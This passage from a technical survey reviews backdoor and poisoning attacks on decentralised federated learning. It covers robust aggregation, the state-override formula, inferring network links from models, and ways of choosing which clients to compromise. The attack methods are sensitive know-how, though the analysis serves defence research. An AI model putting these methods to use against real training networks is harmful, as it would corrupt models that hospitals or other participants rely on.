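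A ring fails both conditions even for $F = 1$. If one half of the ring starts at 0 and the other half at 1, a client at the border has only one neighbour with a different value, discards that value as a possible lie, and keeps its own. The two halves never agree, even if no client is malicious. More neighbours don't necessarily solve this. If two groups of ten are fully connected internally and each client has one link to the other group, every client has ten neighbours, as in the regular graph above, but the two groups can get stuck in the same way. A complete graph of 20 clients meets both conditions for $F = 3$.

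Agreement within the honest range doesn't prevent backdoors, because every number in a backdoored model can lie within the range of the honest models while their combination still responds to the trigger. Uneven data widens that range. The attacker may also exceed $F$. Syros and colleagues tested a rule that drops the highest and lowest value for each number in the model, which corresponds to $F = 1$, and the backdoor still reached 100%. But six of their 60 clients were malicious, and clients had 12 neighbours on average. Even if the malicious clients had been placed at random, about a third of honest clients would have had two or more malicious neighbours, and Syros and colleagues chose well-connected clients to be malicious. The test therefore doesn't show whether the rule would fail when each honest client has at most one malicious neighbour.

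A defence of this kind also needs someone to set $F$. The defender in Bouchiha and colleagues knows neither the global nor the local share. *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares its defence, DFL-Dual, with two rules that use the exact number of malicious neighbours each honest client has, which real clients wouldn't know.

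### Two honest clients out of ten

Sun and colleagues also test the largest share of malicious clients in these studies. In a network of ten clients, 80% are malicious, and the two honest clients are linked to each other.

When malicious clients scaled up their models on handwritten digits, plain aggregation had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and an accuracy of 11%. Guessing among the ten classes would give roughly the same accuracy, so the attack broke the model instead of hiding a backdoor in it. DFL-Dual kept accuracy at 95.9% and ASR at 0.7%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, DFL-Dual reached 43.6% accuracy and 4.4% ASR, compared with 50.0% accuracy for plain aggregation without an attack.

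These are good results, but it's unclear what the honest clients gained from taking part. A client that ignores all its neighbours is immune to their backdoors, and a tenth of the digit images may be enough to train a decent model alone. The test has no baseline client that trained by itself, so we can't tell whether DFL-Dual let the honest clients learn from each other or sensibly stopped them from collaborating at all. The setting is a useful stress test for a filter, but two honest clients in a network of ten would have little reason to stay.

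### When clients can choose their neighbours

All the shares above assume a fixed graph. Pasquini and colleagues argue that decentralised protocols tend not to restrict whom a client connects to, and that proponents of these protocols advertise this freedom because it lets clients group themselves by similar data or computing power. In their own experiments, though, Pasquini and colleagues use fixed graphs and assume that the clients set them up honestly beforehand.

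If the attacker can add links at will, a small global share no longer implies a small local one. Suppose the three malicious clients in the earlier ring of 20 link to everybody. An honest client that had two honest neighbours now has five neighbours, three of them malicious. The attacker's local share around that client rises from 0% to 60%, while its global share stays at 15%.

A single well-placed client can do more than that. Suppose the victim takes a plain average of $m$ models, its own included, and the attacker wants the result to be a model $\tilde{w}$ of its choice. It sends the victim

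$$w_A = m\,\tilde{w} - \sum_{j \neq A} w_j$$

where the sum covers the other $m-1$ models in the average. When the victim adds everything up, the other models cancel and $\tilde{w}$ is all that remains. For a single number, let the victim's own value be 2 and its honest neighbours' values 3 and 4. An attacker that wants 10 sends $4 \cdot 10 - 9 = 31$, and the average of 2, 3, 4 and 31 is indeed 10. Pasquini and colleagues call this a state-override attack.

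Bouchiha and colleagues' formula, which gives a client's own model half the weight, doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can send 47 instead of 31. Taking the median of the received models prevents it in this example. The median of 3, 4 and 47 is 4, which the victim averages with its own model to get 3. Pasquini and colleagues write that robust aggregation can hamper the attack but not rule it out.

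The attacker needs every other model in the victim's average to calculate what to send, so it must be a neighbour of the victim and of all the victim's other neighbours. It also has to see their models before it sends its own. If the protocol makes everyone send at the same time, the attacker can use the models from the previous round, which Pasquini and colleagues found worked about as well. The attacker has to know who the victim's neighbours are, but it doesn't need a map of the network. It can search its own neighbours for the group whose models from the last round have the average closest to the model the victim has just sent.

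On most fixed, sparse graphs, the attacker won't be linked to its victim's other neighbours. On a ring of 20 clients, for example, a malicious client is never linked to its victim's other neighbour. A complete graph links every client to every other, so a malicious client that can send each neighbour a different model can override every honest client in the same round. An attacker that can choose its neighbours freely can create the links it needs on a sparse graph too.

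Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined model to each client, would keep an attacker with one client from seeing the individual models it needs. But Pasquini and colleagues show that an attacker with two clients can get around it. If the two receive sums that differ by only one client's model, the attacker can subtract one sum from the other to recover that model.

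Pasquini and colleagues use the attack to study privacy. They plant parameters that make the victim's next update leak its training images, then reconstruct those images. They mention that the same method could plant a backdoor but don't test it, so they report no ASR to compare with the other studies. They also don't measure whether the victim's later training, or models received from honest clients in later rounds, would gradually remove such a backdoor if the attacker stopped.

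Keeping the graph fixed would block much of this, but Pasquini and colleagues point out that it is hard to enforce without a coordinator that knows the whole network. A malicious coordinator could arrange the links to its own advantage, and the clients would again have to trust a central party. Clients could instead accept links only from participants they trust, which may be realistic for hospitals that already work together but is much less realistic for phones owned by strangers.

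## What the attacker knows about the network

An attacker's view of the network is the set of links it can list. With a local view, it can list only the links that have one of its own clients at one end. With a full view, it can list every link. A partial view is anything in between. If $E$ is the set of all links, $E_M$ the links that touch a malicious client and $K$ the links the attacker can list, then

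$$\text{local: } K = E_M \qquad \text{partial: } E_M \subsetneq K \subsetneq E \qquad \text{full: } K = E$$

An attacker with a local view can know more of the graph than one with a partial view if its clients are better placed. The 20-client network with three hubs from the first section has 37 links. The attacker with three adjacent clients on hub A's stretch of the ring can list seven of those links. If it also learned who A's other neighbours are, it would have a partial view and could list 12. An attacker that controls the three hubs can list 20 from its local view alone, because more than half of the links end at a hub.

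These counts assume that malicious clients pool what they see. If they do, and their positions are random, the average share of links they can list depends only on how many of them there are. With $m$ malicious clients out of $n$, it is

$$1 - \frac{(n-m)(n-m-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For three clients out of 20 this gives 28%, on a ring as on any other graph.

The share of links describes an attacker's partial view more clearly than the share of clients. Syros and colleagues describe a weaker attacker that observes, for example, 20% of the clients, which would be 12 clients on their random graph with 60 clients and 166 links. Twelve clients picked at random would reveal about 60 links if observing a client reveals all its links, but about six if it reveals only links to other observed clients.

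### Links, models, data and rules

An attacker can know the graph without knowing other clients' models, data or aggregation rules. The strongest attacker in Syros and colleagues' paper knows every link, but sees only the model updates that neighbours send to the clients it controls. It therefore knows which clients are hubs, but can't see a hub's model unless it controls the hub or one of the hub's neighbours.

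Research on federated learning with a server uses similar terms with a different meaning. In *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024), an attacker with "partial knowledge" knows the data and updates of its own clients, and one with "full knowledge" knows the entire system. By that definition, Syros and colleagues' attacker has only partial knowledge, even though it sees the whole graph. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* also assumes that malicious clients know exactly when every client will send its update. Knowing this would help with the state-override attack, in which the malicious client has to see the other models before it sends its own.

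Watching network traffic doesn't necessarily reveal the communication graph either. In Syros and colleagues' system, a client publishes its updates to a channel, its neighbours subscribe to that channel, and other clients may forward the packets. An observer who sees which machines exchange packets therefore sees a different graph. A list of the subscriptions would reveal the communication graph.

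Theorists often avoid the question of knowledge by allowing malicious clients to send anything at all. A guarantee that holds for every possible message also holds for an all-knowing attacker, because knowledge only affects honest clients through what the attacker sends. He (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, proves a guarantee of this kind for arbitrary communication graphs. Training gets close to a point where it can't easily improve further, with a remaining error of order

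$$\frac{\delta_{\max}\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2}$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total weight that any honest client gives to malicious neighbours, $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest clients' data differs, and $\gamma$ measures how well connected the honest clients are. The attacker's knowledge doesn't appear in the formula, but an attacker with a map of the network can choose clients that raise $\delta_{\max}$ or lower $\gamma$. The guarantee covers only the main task, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor in a model that has learned that task well.

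| Study | Links the attacker can list | What it knows of models, data and rules | When it knows the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syros and colleagues, strongest attacker | All | Updates sent to its own clients; those clients' data and settings | Before it chooses its clients |
| Syros and colleagues, weaker attacker | Some | The same | Before it chooses its clients |
| Liu and colleagues | Those of its own clients | Models its clients receive; its own clients' data | During training |
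| Bouchiha and colleagues | Those of its own clients | Neighbours' models; its own clients' data, rules and settings | During training |
| Feng and Stiller | Not stated | Not stated, though it controls training at its own clients | Not stated |
| Fang and colleagues | All | Everyone's training data and aggregation rules | From the outset |
| He | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The gap in Feng and Stiller hardly matters for their main tests, because these use a complete graph, where knowing the topology doesn't help an attacker. It could matter in their tests on rings and random graphs, where nodes' positions differ.

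An attack may use much less knowledge than the threat model allows. The LIE attack, which Fang and colleagues test, doesn't require knowledge of other clients' aggregation rules, so a defence that withstands it may still fail against an attacker who makes full use of those rules. They also test the Dissensus attack, which is specific to decentralised learning and is designed to stop honest clients from reaching agreement.

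### Knowledge before and during training

An attacker that knows the graph before it takes over any clients can use the graph to choose which ones to take over. In *Topology-Dependent Privacy Bound for Decentralized Federated Learning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) study such an attacker, which wants to learn about private data and takes over the clients with the most neighbours first. Syros and colleagues use the same approach for backdoors, and report that knowing only part of the graph can be enough for a successful attack.

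Knowledge gained during training usually comes too late to affect where malicious clients are placed, but it can still guide what they do. For example, they could send a stronger update to a neighbour that passes models on to many others. The attackers in Liu and colleagues' paper can't choose their positions, but they estimate how far apart they are and divide the trigger between them accordingly.

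Late knowledge can still guide placement if the attacker can take over more clients during training, or if the same clients train again on the same graph. For example, if a group of hospitals retrains its model every month without changing its links, an attacker can use what it learned in January to decide which hospital to break into in February.

### Recovering the links from the models

An attacker who doesn't know the network's topology may be able to infer it. In *From Models to Network Topologies*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) do this using only the clients' models, because clients that average with each other end up with similar models.

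In a simple example, the clients form a large ring and all start from the same model. Each makes an update of the same size in a direction unrelated to the others, then takes a plain average with its two neighbours. The averages of two adjacent clients share two of their three updates, so the cosine similarity between the changes in their models is 2/3 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The similarity is 1/3 for clients two hops apart and 0 for clients three hops apart. An attacker who has all these changes can work out the order of the clients in the ring.

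If the clients only averaged their models, the models would all become the same. Local training keeps them different, which preserves the signal.

Feng and colleagues compare six signals of whether two clients are linked. Three require both models and data: the error of one client's model on another client's data, how uncertain its predictions on that data are, and how much they change when the inputs change slightly. The other three require only models: the cosine similarity of two models, the distance between them, and the difference between their latest updates. In an example with 20 clients in a star, where one hub is linked to every other client, error and cosine similarity best separated linked from unlinked pairs. They use error when the attacker has the clients' data and cosine similarity when it doesn't.

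It then defines five scenarios. If the attacker knows some links, it trains a small neural network on pairs whose link status it knows and applies it to the rest. If the attacker knows no links, it uses a different neural network to find structure in the signals themselves. The figures below are the lowest and highest averages these two methods reached across six datasets.

| Scenario | Models | Datasets | Known links | F1 | AUC |
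|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | All | Some | 0.85–0.89 | 0.83–0.87 |
| 2 | All | None | Some | 0.79–0.83 | 0.72–0.80 |
| 3 | All | All | None | 0.66–0.89 | 0.69–0.88 |
| 4 | All | None | None | 0.59–0.67 | 0.76–0.80 |
| 5 | Some | None | None | not tested | not tested |

F1 combines the share of real links that the attack finds with the share of its reported links that are real. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a linked pair a higher score than an unlinked one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

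The tests use five image datasets and one dataset of malware behaviour. They run on rings, stars and random graphs of 10 to 30 clients, and on 27 real network layouts with 12 to 87 nodes. These layouts come from communication and infrastructure networks, not from federated learning systems. Training lasts as many rounds as there are clients.

F1 makes the attack look more accurate than it is. In scenario 1, logistic regression, a comparison method, had an F1 of 0.80 on five of the six datasets even though its AUC was 0.500, no better than guessing. The main method's F1 of 0.85 to 0.89 is therefore only a modest gain over a method that had learned nothing about the links. Its gain in AUC is much clearer. In scenario 3, at least one standard method had a higher F1 than Feng and colleagues' method on four of the six datasets, although they write that their method for scenarios 3 and 4 ranks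 best on every dataset.

An AUC of 0.79 isn't enough for an accurate map of the network. In a network with 20 clients and 40 links, 150 pairs of clients are unlinked. An attack with that AUC might correctly classify 72% of the linked pairs and 72% of the unlinked pairs. It would then identify about 29 of the real links and 42 that don't exist, so most of the links on its map would be wrong.

But an attacker who only wants to find hubs can use an inaccurate map. At the same error rates, a client with 12 neighbours would appear on the map with about 11 on average, and a client with three with about seven. Hubs still tend to show more neighbours than other clients, as long as the errors don't affect hubs much more.

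Several conditions make the attack weaker:

- In scenarios 3 and 4, where the attacker knows no links to begin with, F1 falls as the network grows. Feng and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being sparser. With some known links, network size makes little difference.
- Very uneven data, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, lowers F1 in all four scenarios, and most of all when the attacker knows no links.
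- With three passes over the local data per round instead of ten, the models fit each client's own data less closely and F1 is lower.
- Differential privacy, which adds noise to what clients share, cut F1 in scenario 1 from 0.889 to 0.687 with ten clients and from 0.824 to 0.637 with 20.

The last result comes from a random graph in which half of all pairs of nodes are linked. It is also hard to interpret without the matching AUC, because guessing alone can produce a high F1.

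### What malicious clients can infer from their own positions

All four tested scenarios give the attacker every client's model. The attack began in Gao's (2024) master's thesis, *Novel Topology Inference Attacks on DFL*, which has two scenarios, both with information from all clients. An attacker with a local view normally gets models only from its own clients and their neighbours. This is closest to scenario 5, except that the attacker also knows its own links. Feng and colleagues leave scenario 5 for future work and expect full reconstruction to be difficult because the attacker doesn't know how many clients there are.

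How close a local view comes to the tested scenarios depends on the graph. Suppose three malicious clients in a network of 20 have random positions and pool everything they receive:

| Average over random positions | Ring | Regular graph, ten neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| Links they can list | 5.7 of 20 | 28.4 of 100 |
| Clients whose models they have, including their own | 8.1 of 20 | 18.5 of 20 |

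On the regular graph that Bouchiha and colleagues use, three malicious clients that can communicate with each other know nearly every client's model and more than a quarter of the links, which is close to scenario 2. On the ring, they know fewer than half of the models.

The map would be of little use on the regular graph, though, because every client has ten neighbours and there are no hubs to find. It would be more useful on a sparse graph with hubs, but an attacker whose clients are poorly connected receives few models there. An attacker that already controls the hubs receives many models but doesn't need the map to find the hubs.

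Dense graphs with hubs are the most worrying case. On the scale-free graph in Syros and colleagues, clients have 19 neighbours on average, so three malicious clients at random positions could receive up to about 70% of the honest clients' models. Testing the attack on such a graph, using only the models those three clients receive, would show whether attackers can build a useful map of the network from a local view.

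An attacker can also use what it knows about the links to infer other clients' models. In *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024), the attacker knows the whole graph and all the averaging weights, but sees only the models its neighbours send. It follows the protocol and tries to recover other clients' private data. Suppose each client holds a single number and the attacker's is 2. Its neighbour first sends 4, its own number, and then 5 after one round of averaging. If the attacker knows that the neighbour averages equally over itself, the attacker and one other client, it can work out that the other client's number is $3 \cdot 5 - 2 - 4 = 9$. If the neighbour averages equally over itself, the attacker and two other clients, the attacker learns only that those two clients' numbers add up to 14. Without the graph, it can't tell these two cases apart.

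Each further message gives the attacker another equation, so it can recover data from more distant clients. The attack is harder in real training because the clients' updates change from round to round, and the method needs similar starting models and a small learning rate. El Mrini and colleagues still reconstructed training images accurately from clients up to 26 hops away on a line of 31 clients.

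Their attack requires knowledge of every link in the network, and the tested versions of the attack by Feng and colleagues require access to every client's model. A malicious client with only a local view starts without that knowledge or access.

### Whether a graph can stay hidden

El Mrini and colleagues argue against relying on the graph's secrecy. Secrecy would offer some protection if attackers had to infer the graph, but the graph is often public. Universities announce which hospitals they work with, US regulators require financial institutions to disclose certain ties, and anyone can look up who follows whom on some social networks.

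El Mrini and colleagues also argue that harmless-looking statistics can reveal the network's graph. For example, if a client in a network of four is linked to the other three, and the operators announce that the network has three links in total, the client knows the whole graph. A more realistic example is the spectral gap, a number that indicates how quickly averaging spreads information. Operators may publish it so that clients know how many rounds they need. El Mrini and colleagues cite a case in which a client could work out all the links from its own links and this number.

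These arguments show that secrecy can fail, but not how often it does. El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk is hard to quantify, so they prefer to treat the graph as public. That is a cautious assumption for designing a defence, but it isn't evidence that an attacker on a network of privately owned phones would know the graph.

A protocol could go further and hide a client's neighbours from the client. In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of knowledge under secure aggregation, where each client receives only the combined model. A malicious client may know who its neighbours are, only how many it has, or neither. Colluding clients that know who their neighbours are can compare lists to find the ones they share, but those that know only how many they have can't combine their views into a map of the network.

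Hiding clients' names wouldn't achieve much without secure aggregation. If a client sends the same model to all its neighbours, two malicious clients that receive identical models can conclude that they share a neighbour, whatever name the protocol shows them.

Even secure aggregation may not hide the network's structure. The attack by Yu and colleagues tries to recover the individual models and the hidden aggregation weights together, and the weights show which of the unnamed honest clients contribute to each malicious client's aggregate. A unique solution requires at least as many malicious clients as honest ones in the part of the graph being solved, so a few malicious clients with many honest neighbours would not be able to map the network this way. Adding malicious clients doesn't help on a complete graph with equal weights, because they all receive the same aggregate.

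### Changing graphs and random neighbours

The attacks above mostly assume a fixed graph. If links change during training, an old map becomes less accurate, so the attacker has to keep updating it. Inference also gets harder, because the models of two clients that were neighbours for only one round have had little time to become alike. How useful an old map remains depends on what changes. Cars meet different cars every day, for instance, but a taxi that drives all day still meets more of them than a car that is usually parked.

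A changing graph can also help the attacker. El Mrini and colleagues point out that their attack still works on such a graph if the attacker knows the averaging weights in every round. It may expose more clients than on a fixed graph, because the attacker's clients have more neighbours over the whole run.

Drawing neighbours at random removes more of the attacker's advantage. Suppose the 20 clients form a new ring in random order every round, and three of them are malicious. No client is better connected than any other in the long run, so the attacker can't use a map of the network to choose which clients to take over. An honest client's average local share is the same as on a fixed ring with random positions.

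What changes is who is exposed:

| Honest clients that have had a malicious neighbour | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New random ring every round | 30% | 83% | 97% |

On the fixed ring, some clients receive poisoned models directly in every round, while most never do. With random rings, nearly every client receives them, but only occasionally, and honest training has time to weaken the backdoor in between. The attacker also sees almost every client's model at some point, though not all in the same round.

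These benefits depend on who makes the draw. If the clients compute it from a shared random number they know in advance, a malicious client can compute every future graph too. It still can't choose a better position, but it knows in which rounds two malicious clients will be on either side of the same honest one, and can save its strongest updates for those rounds. If each client draws its own neighbours, a malicious client can ignore the draw and contact whichever clients it wants, unless the others can check that the draw was fair.

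## Choosing which clients to compromise

An attacker can choose its positions in the network only if it knows the graph before the attack and is free to pick its targets. Someone who sends phishing emails to hospital staff can decide which hospital to target, but may not know which hospitals exchange models. A malicious hospital inside the consortium may have the full list of links, but it can't move to a better position. Syros and colleagues give their strongest attacker both the knowledge and the freedom, as do Gabrielli and Tolomei. The attacker in Bouchiha and colleagues doesn't know the graph beforehand, and the attackers in Liu and colleagues can't pick their targets.

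An attacker with both still has a hard choice, because there are 34,220 ways to pick three clients out of 60, and training a whole network to test each one is impractical. Attackers therefore use shortcuts that need only the graph.

### Four ways to score a client

Syros and colleagues score every client and compromise the ones with the highest scores. They compare four ways of scoring clients. Let $d$ be a client's number of neighbours and $t$ the number of links among those neighbours.

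- **Degree** is simply $d$. A client with more neighbours sends its poisoned model to more clients.
- **PageRank**, which Google developed to rank web pages, can be pictured as a visitor who walks from client to client along random links and now and then jumps to a random client. A client's score is the share of time the visitor spends there.
- **Effective network size** is $e = d - 2t/d$. It subtracts the average number of links that each neighbour has to the other neighbours. The score is high when a client's neighbours have few links to each other, as when the client is a bridge between separate groups.
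- **The clustering coefficient** is $c = \dfrac{2t}{d(d-1)}$, the share of pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other. Syros and colleagues include it because poisoned updates might circulate well in a tightly knit neighbourhood.

These scores overlap a good deal. Without the random jumps, and with links that run both ways, PageRank is exactly proportional to degree. Combining the last two formulas gives $e = d - (d-1)c$, so if two clients have equally many neighbours, effective size favours the one with the lower clustering coefficient. The 20-client network with three hubs from the first section shows how this works out:

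| | Hub A | Ordinary client in the middle of A's stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 8 | 3 |
| PageRank without jumps | 10.8% | 4.1% |
| Effective network size | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.21 | 0.67 |

An attacker who ranks clients by degree, PageRank or effective size will choose the hubs here, while one who ranks them by clustering coefficient will choose ordinary clients. If the first three measures do about equally well in an experiment, their results are mostly a single finding about well-connected clients.

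### Better placement gave a faster attack

In their main experiments, Syros and colleagues train 60 clients to recognise handwritten digits from EMNIST, with 5,200 examples each and all ten digits equally common. By default, the experiments use the small-world graph and three malicious clients. The malicious clients train with a poisoning ratio of 0.5, make five passes over their data per round and multiply their updates by ten. The results are averages of three runs.

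Clean accuracy rose at about the same pace wherever the malicious clients were, and eventually reached 97%. Syros and colleagues compare the placements at equal accuracy because operators may stop training once the model is good enough. At 90% and 93% accuracy, placement by degree, PageRank or effective size gave roughly twice the attack success of random placement. At 97%, the attack was highly successful under every placement, so knowing the network's structure made little difference.

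Random placement probably caught up because the backdoor passed through honest clients. If every client had 12 neighbours, the average on this graph, about half of the honest clients would have no malicious neighbour under random placement. The attack succeeded almost everywhere, so it must have reached many of these clients indirectly. The tenfold boosting probably helped too.

The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, the set of colour photographs, with three malicious clients out of 30. Placement mainly changed how quickly the attack succeeded, and random placement was slower than placement by degree. The malicious clients poisoned only 0.5% of their data in this test.

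Several further tests kept placement by PageRank and changed something else:

- With one to six malicious clients out of 60, each additional client generally made the attack more successful at a given accuracy. Networks of 80 and 100 clients learned a little more slowly, but the attack still worked.
- With 30 clients and three attackers, the attack succeeded on EMNIST, MNIST (another set of digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Clean accuracy after 200 rounds was 91%, 98% and 76%. Attack success peaked early, while the models were still poor, then dipped before it rose again. Syros and colleagues attribute the dip to honest clients offsetting the boosted updates, and less boosting made the early peak smaller.
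- More uneven data slowed learning and made the attack more successful. Fewer honest clients then have enough correct examples of a given class to counter the boosted updates. Feng and Stiller saw the opposite when they made data very uneven, but their attack didn't boost its updates.

### What a partial view is worth

Syros and colleagues tested a weaker attacker that sees only 12 of the 60 clients. They picked the first visible client at random, then added others up to three hops away, with a probability that halved with each hop. The attacker used PageRank to choose which of these to compromise. After convergence, its success rate was 0.98, compared with 0.99 for an attacker that saw the whole network.

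Random placement also did well after convergence, so the small gap between seeing a fifth of the graph and seeing all of it is little evidence of how useful either view is. Earlier in training, at intermediate accuracy, the full view was consistently better than the partial one when clients had similar data. With mildly uneven data, the results varied so much that the distribution of the data mattered more than how much the attacker could see. Measuring how much seeing 12 clients helps an attacker would require comparing the partial view with random placement at 90% accuracy, where placement still makes a difference.

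### Missed updates

Syros and colleagues also tested the effect of failed connections, which cause clients to miss updates. Each client lost its connection to zero, two, four or six neighbours. More failures generally helped the attacker while clean accuracy was 80% or 90%, but no longer did once it reached 95% or 97%.

They present this as a way for an attacker to amplify a backdoor by causing network failures. But the failures in the experiment were random, so they removed malicious updates as well as honest ones. Suppose a client averages its own update with those of 12 neighbours, one of them malicious. The malicious update has a weight of 1/13, or 7.7%. If six random neighbours drop out, the malicious update has an even chance of being lost and otherwise gets a weight of 1/7, or 14.3%. Its average weight is then 7.1%. An attacker that chose which connections to cut could remove six honest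 updates and give the malicious one a weight of 14.3% every time. That attack could be much stronger than the one they tested.

The attacker's benefit from random failures may partly come from comparing results at equal accuracy. If missed updates slow honest learning, the network needs more rounds to reach 90% accuracy, which gives the attacker more rounds to plant its backdoor.

### Are hubs the problem, or density?

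Syros and colleagues call the scale-free graph the most vulnerable of the three they compare, because an attacker can easily find its hubs with PageRank. But it was also the densest, with an average of 19.2 neighbours per client, against 12.0 on the small-world graph and 5.5 on the random one. It was also the only graph on which accuracy never passed 95% in 200 rounds. If accuracy was also slower to reach 90% there, the attack had more time.

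In their CIFAR-10 results, the attack succeeded sooner on the random and scale-free graphs than on the small-world graph. Neither explanation fully fits this result, because a random graph has no pronounced hubs and, in the 60-client version, it was the sparsest of the three.

Gabrielli and Tolomei come closer to separating the two factors by comparing six types of graph with roughly four to five neighbours per client. Five of the 50 clients are malicious and stamp a white square on 20% of their training images, but otherwise train like the rest, without boosting. After 30 rounds on MNIST, random placement on the scale-free graph gave an average ASR of 19.7%, one of the lowest figures in the comparison. Choosing the clients with the most neighbours raised it to 49.6%.

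Hubs can matter a great deal even without extra density, but only if the attacker compromises them. An attacker that compromises poorly connected clients by chance does badly. The label "most vulnerable" therefore applies only when the attacker can choose its targets. Operators who worry mainly about random break-ins might even prefer a sparse scale-free graph to some alternatives.

### Spreading attackers apart

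Well-connected clients often sit close together and reach many of the same neighbours. Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks*, therefore propose spreading malicious clients across the network. Their method, MaxSpAN-FL, works as follows:

1. Divide the number of clients by the number of attackers. With 25 clients and five attackers, this gives five.
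2. Give every client $g$ an influence region $C(g)$ of about that size, by taking the client itself, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, until the region is full.
3. Pick the first malicious client at random.
4. Add the client whose region overlaps least with the regions of the set $A$ of clients already picked, and repeat until the budget runs out. The overlap is
$$o(g) = \Big|\, C(g) \cap \bigcup_{a \in A} C(a) \,\Big|$$

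They compare this with random placement and with eigenvector centrality, a score under which a client ranks highly if its neighbours do:

$$\lambda\, v_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} v_j$$

Here $v_i$ is client $i$'s score and $\lambda$ is the largest number for which the equation has a solution. The attack in these experiments alters training images to lower the model's overall accuracy, and plants no backdoor. Some of the experiments used geometric graphs, in which clients have random positions on a square and exchange models with those nearby, much like wireless devices. On these graphs, with 25 clients, five of them malicious, clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell to 19.6% when the attackers were spread out, 22.3% when they were chosen at random and 34.8% when they were the most central clients (random guessing would give 10%). On Erdős–Rényi graphs, the attackers' placement made almost no difference.

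Choosing the most central clients worked so badly on geometric graphs because those clients tend to be close together in the same dense part of the graph, where their neighbourhoods overlap. A single attacker doesn't have this problem, and in a network of ten clients, choosing the most central one beat MaxSpAN-FL by about 20%. MaxSpAN-FL places its first client at random, so with one attacker it is the same as random placement.

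*Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) combines spreading the attackers out with choosing central clients. After spreading the attackers out, the method may move each one to its most central neighbour, and may then move it again from there. Moves are less likely when the client's neighbours are tightly linked or when degrees vary a lot across the network. On geometric graphs, this hybrid reduced accuracy to 19.9%, compared with 20.6% for spreading alone. On sparse scale-free graphs, choosing clients by centrality alone did slightly more damage, reducing accuracy to 19.3%, compared with 20.4% for the hybrid.

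The largest reported advantage for the hybrid is 678.6% over the next best placement, with two attackers among 25 clients. This percentage compares the total accuracy lost over the rounds under each placement, so it can be very large if the next best placement did hardly any damage. Plain spreading beat random placement by 17.2% on geometric graphs with a short connection range and by 21.8% on those with a long range, but lost by 1.8% at a medium range. The dip has no obvious cause, and chance may explain some of these differences.

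They also offer a mathematical argument against relying on eigenvector centrality alone. It gives a lower bound on how far the attack moves the clients' models, roughly

$$\text{deviation} \;\ge\; \big(\text{attackers' push, weighted by } v\big) - \big(\text{honest clients' reaction, weighted by } v\big)$$

Choosing central attackers raises the first term of the lower bound, but the second depends on the honest clients' data and on how many attackers are near them. The most central set therefore needn't maximise the bound. The proof assumes an undirected graph in which every client has the same number of neighbours. If such a graph is connected, all clients have the same eigenvector centrality, so the score can't be used to choose between them. A placement could also do the most damage without maximising the lower bound. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof against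 choosing attackers by centrality alone.

### Testing the idea on backdoors

Spreading attackers evenly over the network may help them plant a backdoor as well as lower accuracy, though these are different goals. Liu and colleagues provide some early evidence that it helps with backdoors. When several attackers each trained on a piece of the trigger, the backdoor succeeded far more often if they were evenly spread than if they were not.

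Gabrielli and Tolomei tested MaxSpAN-FL directly with their white-square backdoor, in the version without moves. They also propose a placement score of their own, which takes the displacement formula from the section on how backdoors spread and averages it over the honest clients:

$$\Phi_T(B) = \frac{1}{|H|}\, \mathbf{1}_H^{\top} \sum_{t=1}^{T} W^t\, \mathbf{1}_B$$

$B$ is the set of malicious clients and $H$ the set of honest ones, with indicator vectors $\mathbf{1}_B$ and $\mathbf{1}_H$. The score measures how much of what the attackers inject reaches the average honest client within $T$ rounds. It is computed for the whole set, so it accounts for overlap between the malicious clients. To find a good set, the attackers repeatedly add the client that raises the score most, then swap single clients in and out until no swap raises it further. They need to know the graph, the averaging weights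 and the number of rounds, but they don't need data or trial runs.

| Average ASR after 30 rounds | Random | Degree | Eigenvector | Spread out | Exposure score with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of five, linked in a ring | 38.6% | 37.0% | 26.9% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Ten groups of five, more links between groups | 41.4% | 39.1% | 32.6% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| Geometric | 32.3% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 35.6% | 48.9% |
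| Scale-free | 19.7% | 49.6% | 39.2% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| Core of 10 clients, periphery of 40 | 17.0% | 50.4% | 46.6% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
| Five communities, uneven degrees | 27.2% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 29.7% | 64.7% |

Spreading out the compromised clients also helps backdoor attacks, though how much depends on the graph. Spreading beat random placement on all six graphs, by 3 to 15 points. On the first three, it also beat choosing the clients with the most neighbours (highest degree), while choosing by eigenvector centrality was worse than random placement. On the other three, where some clients have many more neighbours than others, choosing by degree was 15 to 26 points better than spreading.

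Each figure comes from only five runs, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. The margin of error for spreading on the last graph is nearly 23 points. Gabrielli and Tolomei also stopped malicious clients from aggregating each other's models, which removes one possible advantage of making them neighbours.

Research on other networks supports a similar conclusion. *Joint Centrality Distinguishes Optimal Leaders in Noisy Networks* (Fitch and Leonard, 2014) studies networks in which a few leaders know a signal and the other nodes pick it up from their neighbours. Fitch and Leonard prove that the best single leader is the most central one, by a measure that takes all paths through the network into account. The best group of noise-free leaders balances this centrality with coverage of the network. A malicious client that ignores incoming models and keeps sending the same poisoned one acts much like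 such a leader, although the paper measures how accurately the other nodes track the signal, not whether a trigger works.

### Two clusters and one link

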